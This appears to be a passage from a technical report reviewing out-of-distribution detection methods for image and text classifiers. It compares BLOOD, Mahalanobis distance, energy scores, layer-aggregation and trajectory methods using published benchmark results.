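Low entropy means the ID images have similar scores. The entropy is log 10, or 2.30, if the scores fall evenly into ten bins, and 0 if they all fall into one. The idea is that a narrow range of ID scores leaves more room for OOD images to stand out. But a set of layers that gave every image the same score, ID or OOD, would also have an entropy of 0, so the criterion relies on the candidates already being reasonable detectors.

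Compared with using the last layer alone, the method lowered mean FPR95 from 42.3% to 30.7% with ImageNet as ID data and the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. The gain was largest for images of textures, where FPR95 fell from 57.3% to 25.5%, but for SUN, a collection of scenes, FPR95 rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. For most models, the last layer worked better than any single intermediate layer. Differences between the detectors may explain the apparent conflict with the results for text. CLIP's projection was trained only on the last layer's output, while a Mahalanobis detector can estimate separate averages for each layer.

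Combining layers barely changed the results for ViTs trained on labelled images. These ViTs are closer to the classifiers in this report than CLIP is, so the gains seen with CLIP may not carry over to those classifiers. De la Jara and colleagues call the method training-free, but it is open-box because it needs ID images.

### Choosing layers separately for each input

One fixed set of layers may suit some inputs but not others. In *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026), De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe present Voyager, which selects a set for each image. As before, every set includes the last layer, and the score is the average confidence over the layers in the set. With 12 layers and sets of up to nine, there are 1,981 possible sets. A small network called a router selects one based on the image's features, while CLIP itself stays unchanged.

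The router has to learn which sets separate ID from OOD images, so it needs examples of both. Voyager uses a few ID images and collects images from Wikimedia Commons as substitutes for OOD images. It searches for objects that are related to the ID classes but at least two steps away from them in WordNet, a database of word meanings. During training, the router learns to prefer sets that accept the ID images and reject the web images. Voyager uses the web images only for training.

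Voyager had a mean FPR95 of 18.9% on ImageNet, compared with 30.7% for the fixed choice in *Mysteries of the Deep*. Part of that difference comes from the underlying score, which on ImageNet is a version of CLIP's confidence that also examines parts of the image. With the last layer alone, this version lowers FPR95 from 42.3% to 35.3%. The web images also help, since Voyager's FPR95 rose to 27.4% when the researchers replaced them with artificial outliers made from ID images.

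Text classifiers could use a similar router, but its builder would need both ID texts and suitable OOD texts.

### Following one input from layer to layer

The methods for CLIP treat each layer as a separate source of evidence. Another group of detectors uses the whole sequence of representations, called a trajectory. In June 2023, slightly before BLOOD, *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposed detecting images whose trajectories differ from those typical of the training set.

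De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, look for inputs whose representations change unexpectedly from layer to layer. Using labelled ID images, they average the representations of each class at every layer to get the class's typical route through the network. They subtract this route from the representations of each image in the class, which leaves the part specific to that image. They then train a small network to predict this remainder at one layer from the remainder at the layer before.

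The OOD score adds up the prediction errors over all layers and all entries of the vectors:

D(x) = Σ_l Σ_d (actual − predicted)² / σ²

Here σ² is the usual squared error for that entry on ID images. An error of 2 adds 16 to the score if the usual error is 0.5, but only 1 if the usual error is 2. The score therefore gives most weight to changes that are normally easy to predict.

The trajectory score supplements a detector that uses the final representation. De la Jara and colleagues remove the part of D that that detector's score already predicts, then add the rest with a weight of 0.3. They tested this on 38 image models and several standard benchmarks, leaving out MNIST, where detection was already close to perfect. The table covers the remaining 152 combinations of model and benchmark.

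| Detector using the final representation | Combinations improved | Mean fall in FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 131 of 152 | 4.3 points |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 142 of 152 | 8.7 points |
| X-Mahalanobis | 106 of 152 | 2.7 points |
| Nearest neighbours | 127 of 152 | 8.8 points |

The gain was smallest for X-Mahalanobis, which already combines several layers. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from using more layers, whatever method combines them. Gains were largest for far-OOD images and images with obvious visual disruption, and least reliable for the hardest near-OOD images on ImageNet.

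One control experiment also bears on BLOOD's hypothesis. In all 16 comparisons, the prediction network did better when it received the same image's previous representation than when it received another image's, so successive layers share information about the individual image. But predicting an earlier layer from a later one was easier than predicting forwards, and performance stayed similar when the researchers put the layers in a different fixed order. De la Jara and colleagues conclude that the layers are consistent with one another but that the forward direction has no special role. If this is also true of text classifiers, a detector could work by finding inconsistencies between layers, even if features don't progress naturally from simple to abstract.

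*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) uses a similar measure to look for false statements by language models. It uses the angle between representations in neighbouring layers and a learned weight for each layer.

The table compares the data that BLOOD and the three more recent image detectors need.

| Method | What it measures | Data needed | Main comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOD | How much each layer amplifies small changes | None | Detectors using outputs or weights |
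| *Mysteries of the Deep* | Mean confidence over one set of layers | Unlabelled ID images and class names | Other CLIP detectors |
| Voyager | Mean confidence over layers chosen for each image | A few ID images, class names and web images as OOD examples | Other CLIP detectors |
| *Representation Trajectories Matters* | Errors in predicting each layer from the previous one | Labelled ID training images and held-out ID images | Mahalanobis variants and nearest neighbours |

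The main comparisons for the three image methods don't include BLOOD as a baseline, although *Representation Trajectories Matters* cites it as related work. The results therefore don't show how much the extra data improve detection over BLOOD, or whether the gains would carry over to fine-tuned text classifiers.

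## What do training data and retraining add?

ID examples show how a model's internal representations of familiar inputs are distributed, which the weights alone don't record. In tests by Jelenić and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance, which uses this information, had a mean AUROC of 92.5% with RoBERTa and 90.0% with ELECTRA, compared with 83.4% and 82.0% for energy. It also beat BLOOD in 15 of 16 model-dataset combinations. Temperature scaling, ReAct and a five-model ensemble also need data or training, but their mean AUROCs were all between 81.6% and 83.2%.

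### Choosing a temperature with validation data

Jelenić and colleagues set the temperature T to the value that minimises the average −log p of the correct class on labelled ID validation examples. This measure penalises confident mistakes heavily, so an overconfident classifier gets a T above 1, which lowers its highest probabilities. The fit uses no OOD inputs, and any improvement in detection is a side effect.

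With three or more classes, unlike with two, T can change how maximum probability ranks inputs, as in this example.

| Logits | Highest probability, T = 1 | Highest probability, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| (12, 9, 0) | 0.953 | 0.657 |
| (4, 0, 0) | 0.965 | 0.576 |

At T = 1 the result depends almost entirely on the gap between the two highest logits, which is 3 for the first input and 4 for the second. At T = 4 the lowest logit also affects the result, and the order of the two inputs reverses.

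The text results fit this account. Compared with plain maximum probability, temperature scaling barely changed RoBERTa's AUROC on SST-2, which has two classes (71.7% to 71.6%), but raised it on BigPatent, which has nine (70.2% to 86.0%). Energy reached 85.8% on BigPatent without any validation data, so temperature scaling adds little for a user who already has the logits.

### Capping activations with ReAct

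ReAct assumes that some OOD inputs get large logits because a few of their activations are abnormally high. It runs the training examples through the model and finds a high percentile of the penultimate-layer activations (Jelenić and colleagues used the 90th in their tests). For each new input, it caps that layer's activations at this value, then computes the energy as usual.

Suppose the cap is 3 and a class's logit is the sum of four activations. An OOD input with activations (9, 2, 1, 0) has a logit of 12, higher than the 10 of an ID input with (3, 3, 2, 2). Capping changes the OOD input's activations to (3, 2, 1, 0) and lowers its logit to 6, while the ID input's logit stays at 10.

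On the text classifiers, ReAct lowered energy's mean AUROC by less than 0.3 points with both RoBERTa and ELECTRA. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared detectors on 44 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, using five OOD datasets. In this comparison, ReAct lowered energy's mean FPR95 from 53.0% to 51.0%, but raised it from 95.9% to 99.4% on one ResNet-50.

### Measuring distance from the training data

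A nearest-neighbour detector stores the representation of every training example and scores a new input by its distance to the closest ones. It needs no class labels and makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but storing and searching the representations takes memory and time. For BigPatent's 20,792 training texts, with 768 numbers each, it stores about 16 million numbers.

Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored examples with a summary. It takes the mean representation of each class, μ_c, and one covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how far examples typically lie from their class mean in every direction:

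μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ_i h_i, over the N_c training examples of class c

Σ = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_i (h_i − μ_c)(h_i − μ_c)ᵀ, over all N training examples

The OOD score of an input with representation h is its squared distance to the closest class:

min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. For example, a single class might have its mean at (0, 0), a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and no correlation between them. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/1 = 4, so the second point is more likely to be OOD.

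The summary can also hide gaps in the training data. If the positive film reviews in a training set formed two separate clusters, one for comedies and one for documentaries, their mean would lie in the empty space between the clusters. A patent abstract located exactly at that mean would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero, but a nearest-neighbour detector would find no training example nearby.

From the training data, the formula needs only the class means and the covariance. For the BigPatent classifier, the nine means take 6,912 numbers and the covariance matrix 589,824, together about half a percent of the size of a model with 110 million parameters. A publisher could release these statistics with the model's weights and keep the texts private, and anyone who downloaded the model could then run the detector. Very small classes still need care, because the mean of a class with one example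 is that example's representation.

### What the covariance adds to the weights

The head's weights describe only the directions that separate the classes. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the head has the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The points (0, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 20) all get logits of 0 and 0, so the weights contain no information about whether a second coordinate of 20 is normal. The covariance provides this information by showing that training examples typically lie within about 1 of the mean along that axis.

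Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, showed how much this matters in a ResNet trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They sorted the directions of its 512-dimensional representations from most to least variation in the training data. A simple classifier that used only the first nine directions was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512. With only the other 503, it was 20.5% accurate, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

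Those 503 directions were nonetheless enough for OOD detection. With photographs of house numbers as OOD data, a Mahalanobis distance with one overall mean had an AUROC of 93.9%, whether it used all directions or only those 503. The usual version with class means also had 93.9%, but fell to 88.1% when restricted to its nine most variable directions. OOD images varied more than ID images even along directions where ID images hardly varied, and ordinary distance gives such small deviations too little weight.

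If Mahalanobis distance uses information that the classifier does not use, combining it with a score based on the outputs should improve detection. Kamoi and Kobayashi combined the single-mean version with ODIN and tested it on a kind of OOD data that they had not used to fit the combination. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and Tiny ImageNet as OOD data, AUROC was 68.2% for ODIN, 74.1% for the single-mean distance, and 86.3% for the two together.

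### Evidence from text classifiers

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) ran the first thorough test on text Transformers in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify the intent of voice-assistant requests, then added requests that matched none of the known intents. The datasets included CLINC150, with 150 intents, and ROSTD, with 12. For SNIPS, which has seven, they held some intents out as OOD data and averaged the results over different splits.

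| Dataset | Maximum probability, AUROC | Mahalanobis, AUROC | Maximum probability, FPR95 | Mahalanobis, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 97.1% | 98.4% | 12.5% | 7.3% |
| ROSTD | 99.3% | 99.8% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| SNIPS | 95.3% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 11.2% |

On CLINC150 and SNIPS, the share of OOD requests accepted fell by about two fifths, though the gains in AUROC look small because maximum probability already did well.

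Podolskiy and colleagues also examined why the method works on RoBERTa. After fine-tuning, the 150 class means of CLINC150 were almost perpendicular to one another, and ID requests clustered tightly around them. ID representations therefore lay close to a subspace of about 150 dimensions within the 768-dimensional space. OOD requests could be distinguished in the remaining directions, much as in the image experiment. This pattern was absent from RoBERTa before fine-tuning and from a convolutional network trained on the same task. For the convolutional network on SNIPS, Mahalanobis distance had a lower AUROC than maximum probability (87.1% against 93.7%).

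The detector still wrongly accepted some near-OOD requests, such as "read my friend's text message", which is close to CLINC150's intent for sending text messages. Some apparent errors came from the dataset's labels. For example, annotators had labelled a request for the day's weather forecast as OOD, although weather was a known intent.

### Why the distance works better on some models

The performance of Mahalanobis distance varies widely across image models. Müller and Hein describe a SwinV2 Transformer that classifies 87.1% of ImageNet test images correctly but has an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, a set of OOD images that its makers checked for stray ID images. A Vision Transformer with 84.5% accuracy has an FPR95 of 31.3%.

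They trace the difference to the lengths of the representations. The method treats each class as a normal distribution with the same covariance. In 1,024 dimensions, that would make the lengths within a class nearly equal, but in SwinV2 they varied widely, both within and between classes. Classes with long, widely spread representations inflate the shared covariance, so short representations seem close to some class mean whatever the image shows. With SwinV2, short representations consistently got low OOD scores, for both ID and OOD images. Plain black images and similar synthetic inputs tend to produce short representations, which explains why the detector sometimes accepts these inputs.

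Mahalanobis++ addresses this by dividing every representation by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the score. On SwinV2, this lowered FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. The detector accepted at least 10% of the images in 10 of 17 synthetic test sets without normalisation, and in none with it. Across all 44 models and five OOD datasets, mean FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 48.9% for nearest neighbours.

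Three models got worse by 2.5 to 2.9 points. Two of them were Vision Transformers trained with a particular mix of augmentation and regularisation, and their representations already had the expected lengths.

Müller and Hein tested only images, and fine-tuned text classifiers may gain less. In the RoBERTa classifier for CLINC150, the class means had nearly equal lengths, with a standard deviation of only about 1% of the average. Lengths could vary more across individual texts, which someone with the training activations can check without OOD data.

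### Combining layers

ID examples also make it possible to compute a distance at every layer. The difficulty is to turn a dozen distances into one score without OOD examples to show which layers matter. *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* treats this as a second anomaly-detection problem:

1. Compute a base score, such as Mahalanobis distance, at every layer for every training text.
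2. Do the same for the new text, which gives it one list of scores per class.
3. Use an anomaly detector to measure how unusual each list is compared with the lists for the training texts of that class.
4. Take the lowest result over the classes.

A text can have an unusual list of scores even if no single score is extreme. For example, it may be close to the training data in the lower layers and further away than usual in the upper ones.

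The experiments cover about 180 pairs of ID and OOD datasets in four languages, with up to 150 classes. The table gives mean AUROC for two base scores. Cosine similarity here is measured to the closest training text, so it is a nearest-neighbour score. An isolation forest measures how few random splits are enough to separate a point from the rest of the data. Data depth measures how near a point lies to the edge of the data, using many random directions.

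| How the layers are used | Mahalanobis | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 92% | 92% |
| Plain average over layers | 74% | 93% |
| Isolation forest | 94% | 94% |
| Data depth | 81% | 99% |

The best combination also lowered the share of ID texts wrongly flagged, at a threshold that catches 95% of OOD texts, from 22% to 2%. It beat an oracle that picks the best single layer for each task. But the same aggregation method reduced the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by 11 points, and a user without OOD data could not have known which pairing to choose. The isolation forest is a safer choice because it helped with all three base scores tested. It added 2 points to each of the two scores in the table and 23 points to the third, which is based on data depth and had reached only 66% with the last layer alone. The cosine version also has to leave each training text out of its own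 comparison, because otherwise the text's closest match is itself and every reference score equals 1.

*Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler approach for convolutional image networks. It computes the mean representation of each class at several layers from a small labelled ID set, then scales each mean to length 1. A new image's score at each layer is its cosine similarity to the closest class mean, and the final score is one minus the average over layers. The method suits a small sample because it doesn't estimate a covariance matrix. With ImageNet as ID data and a ResNet-50, its FPR95 was 7.9 points lower than that of Mahalanobis distance. On RegNet, it came second to ReAct, whose AUROC was 3.5 points higher.

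### Looking at every token

Distance-based methods usually represent each text as a single vector. When that vector is an average over the tokens, two very different texts can have nearly the same vector. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with two-token texts. Each ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

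AP-OOD replaces the plain average of the tokens with several weighted averages. For each of M learned vectors w, it weights the tokens z by softmax(β wᵀz), so that tokens pointing along w count for more. It then measures the weighted average along w and compares the result with the same quantity for the pooled training tokens. The OOD score is the sum of the squared differences, up to a constant.

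With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the tokens of an ID text have products wᵀz of 2 and −2 and receive weights of 0.982 and 0.018. Their weighted average along w is 2 × 0.982 − 2 × 0.018 = 1.93, and the pooled training tokens give the same value. Both tokens of an OOD text have a product of 0, so their average is 0 and its squared difference from the training value is about 3.7. If β is 0, all tokens get equal weight, and the method reduces to ordinary Mahalanobis distance when there are as many vectors as dimensions.

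AP-OOD learns the vectors from ID texts alone. It makes the differences small on the training data, and an extra term stops the vectors from shrinking to zero. The language model stays unchanged. Hofmann and colleagues used 100,000 ID texts and a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. The table gives FPR95 for detectors that use the encoder's token vectors.

| OOD texts | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | AP-OOD |
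|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 99.4% | 92.2% | 12.9% |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 88.5% | 64.0% | 5.8% |
| Reddit posts | 51.3% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Casual dialogues | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The improvement is largest where the OOD texts are also news, which suggests that averaging hides mainly small differences.

Classifiers built on BERT use the CLS vector instead of an average, so these gains may not carry over. The closest evidence comes from sound recordings, where Hofmann and colleagues trained a small Transformer to classify seven kinds of industrial machine and treated eight others as OOD. AP-OOD had an FPR95 of 22.4%, compared with 36.4% for maximum probability.

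### Training several models

Someone who controls training can fine-tune several copies of the same classifier separately and average their predicted probabilities. The models should agree on inputs whose class is clear from the training data. On unfamiliar inputs, they may each be confident about a different class, in which case the averaged confidence is low.

An ensemble of five fine-tuned copies raised mean AUROC only slightly over the entropy of a single model, from 79.3% to 81.6% with RoBERTa and from 81.2% to 82.9% with ELECTRA. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that the copies are too alike, since they all start from the same pre-trained weights and differ only in the head's random starting values and the randomness of fine-tuning. Earlier work that found ensembles more effective had trained every network from scratch. Disagreement among classifiers built on different pre-trained models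 might detect out-of-distribution inputs better, but such an ensemble would still multiply the compute needed for every prediction.

### Training on example outliers

Outlier exposure adds OOD examples to the training data and teaches the classifier to be unsure about them. For an ID example x with correct class y, an outlier x′ and K classes, the loss is

−log p_y(x) − (λ/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′)

where λ sets the weight of the outliers. The second term is smallest when every class gets the same probability. If a two-class sentiment classifier gives a patent abstract probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, that term is 1.52 with λ = 1, and it falls to 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.5. Another version adds an extra class for outliers.

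A few OOD examples can be enough to train a detector. In 2021, Fort and colleagues took a Vision Transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are different, as near-OOD data. They left the Transformer unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its representations, covering both the ID classes and the ten OOD classes. The OOD score was the total probability of the OOD classes.

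| OOD training images per class | AUROC, fine-tuned Transformer | AUROC, without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 88.7% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 97.7% |

Mahalanobis distance on the same fine-tuned model had an AUROC of 96.2% without any OOD examples. A test on bacterial DNA was harder. There, a BERT-style model was trained on ten classes of bacteria, and using ten examples from each of 60 OOD classes raised AUROC from 77% to 86%. For CLIP, which needs no training images, adding the names of the OOD classes (here CIFAR-10) to the list of possible labels raised AUROC from 69.5% to 94.7%.

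In all these experiments, the outliers or names came from the same classes as the OOD test data. The results therefore apply to a team that knows which unwanted inputs to expect, such as one that collects the requests its system has already mishandled. They provide little evidence about detecting kinds of input that nobody anticipated.

The usual substitute is a large, varied collection of general text. Hofmann and colleagues trained a version of AP-OOD with up to 10,000 web texts as outliers, and its AUROC rose as they added more. They caution that the detector's boundary depends on the outliers chosen, so it may be in the wrong place if the OOD inputs in actual use look different. Some tasks have no such collection. Recordings of faulty machines, for instance, are hard to gather because faults are rare.

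## How do the three kinds of method compare on the same models?

On the same fine-tuned text classifiers, Mahalanobis distance, an open-box method, is the best detector when the OOD texts come from an unrelated source. Among methods that need no data, the best choice depends on the model. BLOOD_L, the variant of BLOOD that uses only the last transformation, beats the energy score on ELECTRA, but the energy score has the higher average on RoBERTa. These rankings change when the task has only two classes or the OOD texts are closer to the ID texts.

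### Eight tasks and one source of OOD text

Most of the evidence comes from one experiment, in which Jelenić and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and ELECTRA on eight datasets of 5,452 to 22,832 training texts each. The OOD texts were news sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark, and each test used equal numbers of ID and OOD texts. The table gives mean AUROC (%) over five runs with different random seeds.

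| ID dataset | RoBERTa, energy | RoBERTa, BLOOD_L | RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | ELECTRA, energy | ELECTRA, BLOOD_L | ELECTRA, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 71.6 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 78.9 |
| Subjectivity | 75.8 | 74.7 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 77.4 | 81.6 |
| AG News | 76.4 | 62.0 | 82.6 | 79.8 | 80.3 | 86.1 |
| TREC | 96.3 | 95.3 | 96.7 | 97.5 | 98.9 | 97.5 |
| BigPatent | 85.8 | 89.5 | 97.4 | 84.6 | 96.7 | 98.3 |
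| Amazon reviews | 92.4 | 93.2 | 98.4 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| MovieGenre | 86.5 | 85.2 | 95.1 | 80.4 | 90.6 | 93.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 82.7 | 72.0 | 90.7 | 80.8 | 82.5 | 89.1 |
| Mean | 83.4 | 80.6 | 92.5 | 82.0 | 87.0 | 90.0 |

Mahalanobis distance had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Both exceptions were on TREC, where most detectors exceeded 95%.

BLOOD_L beat energy on all eight datasets with ELECTRA, but on only three with RoBERTa. Most of its deficit on RoBERTa comes from AG News and 20 Newsgroups. On the other six, BLOOD_L averaged 85.1% and energy averaged 84.7%. AG News is an awkward test because its ID texts are also news, covering world affairs, sport, business and technology, so many of the OOD sentences could plausibly belong to one of its classes.

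Jelenić and colleagues write in their abstract that BLOOD "outperforms methods with comparable resource requirements". This is fair for ELECTRA but too strong for RoBERTa. BLOOD_L was the best data-free detector in 10 of the 16 combinations, and either BLOOD_L or BLOOD_M, which averages over all layers, was best in 12. Counting both variants gives BLOOD two chances to be best, but a user without examples has to choose one, and BLOOD_M had means of only 75.0% on RoBERTa and 80.0% on ELECTRA. Even if a user could always pick the better variant, the RoBERTa mean would be 84.3%, less than a point above energy.

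Of the four open-box methods, only Mahalanobis distance clearly outperformed the data-free methods. BLOOD_L beat temperature scaling on AUROC in 12 of the 16 combinations, ReAct in 12, and the five-model ensemble in 10.

The version of BLOOD that learns a weight for each layer usually beat both plain variants. But Jelenić and colleagues fitted the weights on 5% of the ID and OOD test texts. This setup is unusually favourable because the OOD examples used for fitting came from the same collection as the rest of the test.

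All these detectors look worse when measured by FPR95. With RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance accepted an average of 32.0% of OOD texts as ID, compared with 56.6% for energy and 59.4% for BLOOD_L. With ELECTRA, the figures were 42.7%, 59.3% and 49.7%. The detectors can also rank differently by FPR95 than by AUROC. On SST-2 with ELECTRA, Mahalanobis distance had a slightly higher AUROC than BLOOD_L, but it accepted 84.5% of OOD texts, compared with 77.7% for BLOOD_L.

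### How firm are BLOOD's leads?

Jelenić and colleagues tested the significance of BLOOD's advantage only against maximum probability, although energy was the stronger baseline on both models. They used a one-sided Mann-Whitney test, which pools the five results of each method and checks whether one method's results tend to rank higher. BLOOD_L was significantly better than maximum probability in 9 of the 16 combinations.

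In 7 of the 12 combinations where a BLOOD variant was the best data-free detector, its lead over energy was smaller than the standard deviation of its own AUROC across five runs. On Amazon reviews with RoBERTa, for example, BLOOD_L scored 93.2% (standard deviation 1.2 points) and energy scored 92.4% (0.8 points). But on BigPatent with ELECTRA, BLOOD_L led by 12 points, and both standard deviations were below two points. A lead smaller than one standard deviation may still be real, because a mean of five runs varies less than a single run, but these results are not enough to establish that.

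The standard deviations come from an appendix table in which three column headings appear to be swapped. Maximum probability and entropy must tie on two-class datasets, but in the table the columns headed "entropy" and "energy" tie instead. Comparison with the main results shows that the "maximum probability" column contains energy, the "entropy" column contains maximum probability, and the "energy" column contains entropy. The comparisons here use the corrected labels.

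On SST-2 with RoBERTa, BLOOD_L's AUROC had a standard deviation of 9.7 points across runs, compared with 1.4 for maximum probability. This variation matters more to someone using a third-party model than to a researcher who can average over seeds, because the user has only one run and, without examples, can't tell whether it was a good one.

### With two classes, maximum probability catches up

Jelenić and colleagues also compared the detectors on their two-class versions of BigPatent, Amazon reviews and MovieGenre. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three datasets and two models.

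| Detector | All classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 79.1% | 89.8% |
| Energy | 86.7% | 89.9% |
| BLOOD_L | 91.2% | 84.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.3% | 97.4% |

With all the classes, BLOOD_L beat maximum probability in all six combinations of dataset and model. With two classes, it did so only on MovieGenre, and it was the best data-free detector only on MovieGenre with ELECTRA.

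Maximum probability likely performed better because fewer ID texts were ambiguous. RoBERTa classified only 64.2% of the BigPatent test texts correctly with nine classes, but 93.5% with two. Jelenić and colleagues also tracked the model's confidence in the correct label during training, and found that fewer texts in the simplified datasets had the unstable confidence that marks an ambiguous example.

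The number of classes doesn't determine the ranking by itself. SST-2 and Subjectivity also have two classes, but BLOOD_L and maximum probability were within about a point of each other in three of the four combinations of dataset and model. BLOOD_L led by 4.3 points in the fourth, SST-2 with ELECTRA.

### OOD texts closer to the training data

News sentences are easy to tell apart from patents, so Jelenić and colleagues added two near-OOD tests. For semantic shift, they trained on the even-numbered topics of 20 Newsgroups and used the odd-numbered topics as OOD data. For background shift, they trained on SST-2 film reviews and used Yelp reviews of businesses as OOD data. The second test comes from *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023). The table gives AUROC.

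| Detector | New topics, RoBERTa | New topics, ELECTRA | Yelp, RoBERTa | Yelp, ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 69.5% | 63.2% | 54.3% | 43.0% |
| Energy | 69.4% | 60.9% | 50.2% | 38.7% |
| BLOOD_L | 61.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% | 59.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 70.6% | 62.5% | 54.2% | 42.6% |
| Ensemble | 68.9% | 65.7% | 49.1% | 41.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 72.0% | 64.2% | 59.4% | 39.3% |

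On new topics, training data helped much less than in the main experiment. With RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance beat maximum probability by 2.6 points, compared with 14 points on the news sentences. With ELECTRA, it won by one point. At the FPR95 threshold, where a detector that flagged texts at random would accept 95% of the texts on new topics, Mahalanobis distance accepted 84.5% with RoBERTa and 93.4% with ELECTRA.

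Jelenić and colleagues suggest that BLOOD is weak here because it is based on how the model encodes a text, while an unknown class mainly affects the outputs. This explanation is speculative, and it is weaker if BLOOD_L measures the classification head, as the paper's definitions imply.

### An independent test on unseen classes

BLOOD has had little independent testing. Gulati, Dong and colleagues (2024) included BLOOD_L among the baselines for a new detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression*. They fine-tuned a smaller relative of RoBERTa, with 82 million parameters, and averaged results over five seeds. In most tests, the OOD data were classes removed from the training data, but CLINC150 comes with its own out-of-scope requests. The table gives AUROC for four of their nine settings.

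| ID data | Maximum probability | Energy | BLOOD_L | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, half the topics | 79.5% | 80.4% | 71.9% | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Banking77 (bank customers' requests), half the intents | 88.3% | 89.0% | 70.1% | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| CLINC150, all 150 intents | 96.4% | 97.1% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| AG News, three of the four topics | 86.1% | 86.7% | 86.2% | 92.1% | 93.1% |

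BLOOD_L had the lowest AUROC of these five detectors in eight of the nine settings and tied with maximum probability in the other, the AG News setting in the table. On CLINC150, when each detector's threshold was set to catch 95% of the out-of-scope requests, BLOOD_L wrongly flagged 58.4% of the ID requests, compared with 12.9% for energy and 9.6% for Mahalanobis distance. BLOOD_L also came last of the five in all three settings when Gulati and colleagues changed the training method, fine-tuning on 20 Newsgroups with a contrastive loss.

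These results agree with the original experiment on new topics. On half of 20 Newsgroups, BLOOD_L was 7.7 points below maximum probability, compared with 7.9 points in the comparable test by Jelenić and colleagues with RoBERTa. On Banking77, it was 18 points below. Part of that larger gap could come from the setup, because Gulati and colleagues represented each text by an average of its token vectors, while Jelenić and colleagues used the CLS vector.

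All nine settings involve unseen or out-of-scope classes, a kind of shift where BLOOD was already weak. Gulati and colleagues did not repeat the test with unrelated news sentences, so their results neither confirm nor contradict BLOOD's best results.

Their results also show that the benefit of training data depends on the method. On half of 20 Newsgroups, Mahalanobis distance scored 7.2 points below energy, which needs no training data, while a nearest-neighbour search through the same ID texts scored one point above energy. Gulati and colleagues' own detector represents an input as a combination of a few cluster centres learned from ID texts and uses the remaining error as the OOD score. It was about as accurate as nearest neighbours on CLINC150 but stored 2,000 centres instead of 15,000 training texts.

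Some of the errors on 20 Newsgroups are understandable. One OOD post, from a medical newsgroup, offers amplifier boards for $20 and reads so much like the posts in the ID for-sale class that no score could easily separate them.

Mahalanobis distance also needs enough examples to estimate its covariance matrix. With ten texts for each of 20 classes, the usual estimate of a 768 × 768 matrix has no inverse because it is based on only 200 texts. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) tests three estimates designed for small samples and compares them with two data-free methods, energy and gradient norm. A team with few labelled texts is unlikely to match the figures that Jelenić and colleagues obtained with thousands.

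### Should a detector flag the Yelp reviews?

BLOOD_L compared best with the other detectors on Yelp, where it beat all of them on both models. With ELECTRA, all the others did worse than guessing. BLOOD_L's results were still poor, since it accepted 91.4% of the Yelp reviews with RoBERTa and 89.4% with ELECTRA at the FPR95 threshold. With RoBERTa, it led Mahalanobis distance by 3.3 points, which is less than either method varied between runs.

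The other detectors fail because both classifiers find the Yelp reviews easier than their own SST-2 test sentences. RoBERTa classified 94.1% of the reviews correctly but only 87.7% of the SST-2 sentences, and ELECTRA classified 95.1% and 88.6% correctly. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that the reviews are easier because they are longer and contain more clues about sentiment, which makes the classifiers more confident. A score based on confidence then ranks the SST-2 sentences, which the models misclassify more often, as more likely to be out-of-distribution.

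As in the earlier Yelp test by Arora and colleagues, a low AUROC is therefore not a flaw if the detector is meant to catch wrong labels.

There is still a reason to flag the reviews. Jelenić and colleagues needed labels to find that the classifiers do well on Yelp. A company whose film-review classifier starts receiving restaurant reviews has no labels for them, and would probably want to know that its inputs have changed so that it can check a sample. A detector that responds to the change of source is useful for that purpose even if most of the classifier's predictions are right, but withholding every flagged prediction would be a mistake.

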